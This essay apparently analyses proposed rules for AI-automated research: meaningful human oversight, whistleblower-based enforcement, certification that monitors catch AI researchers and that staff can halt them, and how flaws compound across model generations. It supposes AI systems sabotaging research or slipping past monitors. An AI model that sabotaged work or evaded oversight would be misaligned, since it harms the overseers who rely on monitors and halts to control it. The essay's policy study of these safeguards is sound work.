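Congress might ban companies from training a frontier model unless people make the main research decisions. A company could then have an employee approve whatever the AI proposes. If the systems ran 1,000 experiments a day, one person approving them all in an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each. SAFE's phrase "meaningful human oversight" would therefore need a precise definition, such as a limit on how many decisions one reviewer may approve, or a rule that reviewers must be able to explain each major change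 to the training method.

Inspectors would have trouble detecting violations of a ban on automated research. Every illegal polygraph test has a witness, the person tested, who may have a reason to complain and can sue. Automated research takes place on a company's own computers and may not obviously injure anyone. The nearest equivalent to the tested worker is an employee who notices that people no longer make the decisions. The ban would therefore depend heavily on protecting whistleblowers and giving inspectors access to computing records.

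Certification would require the company to show, before starting, that its AI researchers would not sabotage the work, that monitors would catch them if they tried, and that staff could stop the process. Even good evidence would apply only to the models tested, and once those models had trained a successor, a different system would be doing the research. If each new generation had a 2 percent chance of introducing an unnoticed dangerous flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw in ten generations would be about 18 percent.

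The regulator could certify every generation separately. If each review took 30 days, the company would wait about ten months for approval of ten generations and lose much of the speed that made automation attractive. Strict certification would work much like SAFE's limit on the pace of development. Lenient certification would be faster, but its certificates would provide little evidence about the later models.

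A ban with conditional permission seems better suited to this case than to frontier models in general. It would cover a narrower class of systems, and the public could keep using existing models, so the main loss would be faster research in the future. Certification would require someone to vouch for systems that nobody had built yet. The law could permit experiments in which AI researchers work with small models on an isolated network and a fixed computing budget. They would not be allowed to train anything more capable than models already in use. Such experiments would show how often flaws pass from one generation to the next. Legislators would need this evidence to decide what should follow a temporary moratorium like California's.

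The lost speed could still do serious harm if automated research would have cured diseases or solved safety problems sooner. Small experiments might also look reassuring because the worst problems appear only in more capable systems. But the strongest objection is that developers abroad might carry on. If they did, an American ban would slow the companies that American inspectors can reach while leaving much of the danger in place. The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier asked for an international effort, and a national ban would work much better as part of one.
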